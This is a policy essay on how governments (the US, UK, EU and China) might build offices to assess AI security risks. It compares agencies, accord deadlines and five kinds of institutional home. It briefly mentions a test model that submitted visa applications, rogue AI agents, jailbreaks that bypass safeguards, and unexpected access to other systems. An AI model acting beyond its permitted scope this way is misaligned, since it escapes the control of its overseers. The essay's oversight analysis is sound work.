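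The Force may do better at collecting information. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* says the Force will develop ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (methods of bypassing a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build this system. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification", which they said they would not tolerate, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

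Prosecutors may be a second source of evidence. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes a Justice Department group that will coordinate cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Force. If the group recorded what the AI model did and what the criminals did themselves in each case, an assessor would learn more than from a count of "AI-assisted" crimes.

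In December the Force also agreed some dates with the six companies that had signed Trump's voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a process for controls on unexpected access to other systems |
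| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can check the minimum standards only if the companies publish them. The phrase "aim to" also allows for a missed date. The accord is not legally binding, so the Force can embarrass a company that falls behind but cannot fine it for breaking the accord.

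The steering committee's report and the end of the Force's 120 days are only 12 days apart. Michael belongs to both groups, and they could agree now on common measures, such as how quickly important systems install urgent patches. But unless somebody extends one of the groups or gives its work to a permanent office, no one will have the job of repeating those measurements in 2028.

### Britain, the European Union and China

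Britain has permanent bodies for this work but divides it among them. AISI tests models, NCSC (part of the intelligence agency GCHQ) tracks attackers and warns their targets, and the new National Agentic Security Unit will deal with rogue AI agents. Together they should have most of the evidence for a net assessment of cyberattacks, including scans that identify unpatched systems.

The division lets AISI's testers work without having to defend the government's record on patching or being interrupted by an emergency at NCSC. But each body can do its own job well without anyone finding out whether hospitals' defences are improving faster than the gangs' attacks. An attack by an AI agent could also involve all three bodies, so they need to agree beforehand who leads.

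Britain also has a minister who could run the programme. Eastern Eye reports that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, will lead work across government to strengthen the country's cyber defences, and that a National Cyber Action Plan will follow. It would make sense for Jarvis to read an assessment, but others should read it too, because his own programme would be part of what is assessed.

The government will also examine how to identify and report "near misses", which could be the most useful data. If a country has three serious AI incidents one year and five the next, the difference could easily be chance. If it has 300 near misses and then 500, chance is very unlikely to explain the increase, although better reporting might account for some of it. An assessor would need to check a sample of organisations to see how many near misses they fail to report.

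The European Union has more legal power over companies than AISI, which depends much more on agreements with them. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. But it has little secret intelligence of its own, because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. It would not be wholly independent either, because it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry.

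China has the longest public planning period of the four. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 listed AI, biology, cyber and nuclear matters among the fields where the state should strengthen its national security capabilities. An official there can point to the plan when asking for money in its third or fourth year. But officials cannot tell from a priority in a plan whether defences are keeping up, and those who have to show progress against a plan may be slow to report that defences are falling behind.

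### Five possible homes

The table compares five kinds of body. The ratings are judgements about a typical body of each kind.

| Body | Secret intelligence | Unreleased laboratory results | Independence from spenders | Dedicated staff | Tenure | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence office, like ONA | strong | weak | strong if it reports directly to the minister | a dozen can be enough | long, but one order can end it | defence minister |
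| Intelligence body | strong | limited | fairly strong | yes | long | head of government |
| Testing institute, like AISI | some | strong, by agreement | moderate | yes | until the next settlement | technology minister |
| Independent commission | only with clearances | by invitation | strong | temporary | one to three years | whoever takes an interest |
| Public-private body | limited | strong, if companies cooperate | weak | partly on loan | as long as members pay | officials and company boards |

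A defence office would know a lot about Chinese forces but little about hospital computers. An intelligence body has better access to a head of government, but its analysts mostly study foreigners, so they would probably write another threat assessment unless their instructions changed. AISI knows the models best, but it would have to learn new skills to measure patching, and its ministers might prefer it to spend its limited money on tests.

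A commission can be blunt because its members don't depend on the department for their next job, but it is temporary. The American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021 and closed that year, before ChatGPT existed. A commission could design the first assessment or review an existing office's record, but it couldn't keep up a series of measurements.

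People such as Philip Zelikow, the historian who directed the 9/11 Commission, have supported public-private bodies. The great advantage of these bodies is access to evidence, much of which companies hold. Companies could lend staff, share early test results and explain what the results mean. They should not vote on the conclusions, for the same reason that the Navy should not have had the last word on its own missiles.

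A large country would probably do best with a new office of about a dozen people, close to the head of government. AISI or its equivalent would supply test results, intelligence agencies would supply what they know about attackers, and health and other ministries would have to supply data on their own defences. The finance ministry should also receive every assessment, because it can move money between departments. The office would publish its measurements of the country's defences, except those that would help an attacker choose a target.

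The strongest objection to a new office is that it would add another body to a crowded field and take scarce experts from the others. A small country with only a handful of AI testers should probably not create one. It could instead ask its testing institute to write the comparison and its national auditor to check it. The case for a new office in Britain would also weaken if AISI and NCSC published a joint assessment with repeated measurements of offence and defence, because they would already be doing most of the office's work.

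A new office would need some protection when it reports an unwelcome finding. A director with a single seven-year term would outlast most ministers and not have to worry about reappointment. A law could also require the government to explain any closure of the office to the legislature and to pass the office's measurements to the national auditor. A later government could then restart the work without losing the earlier data.
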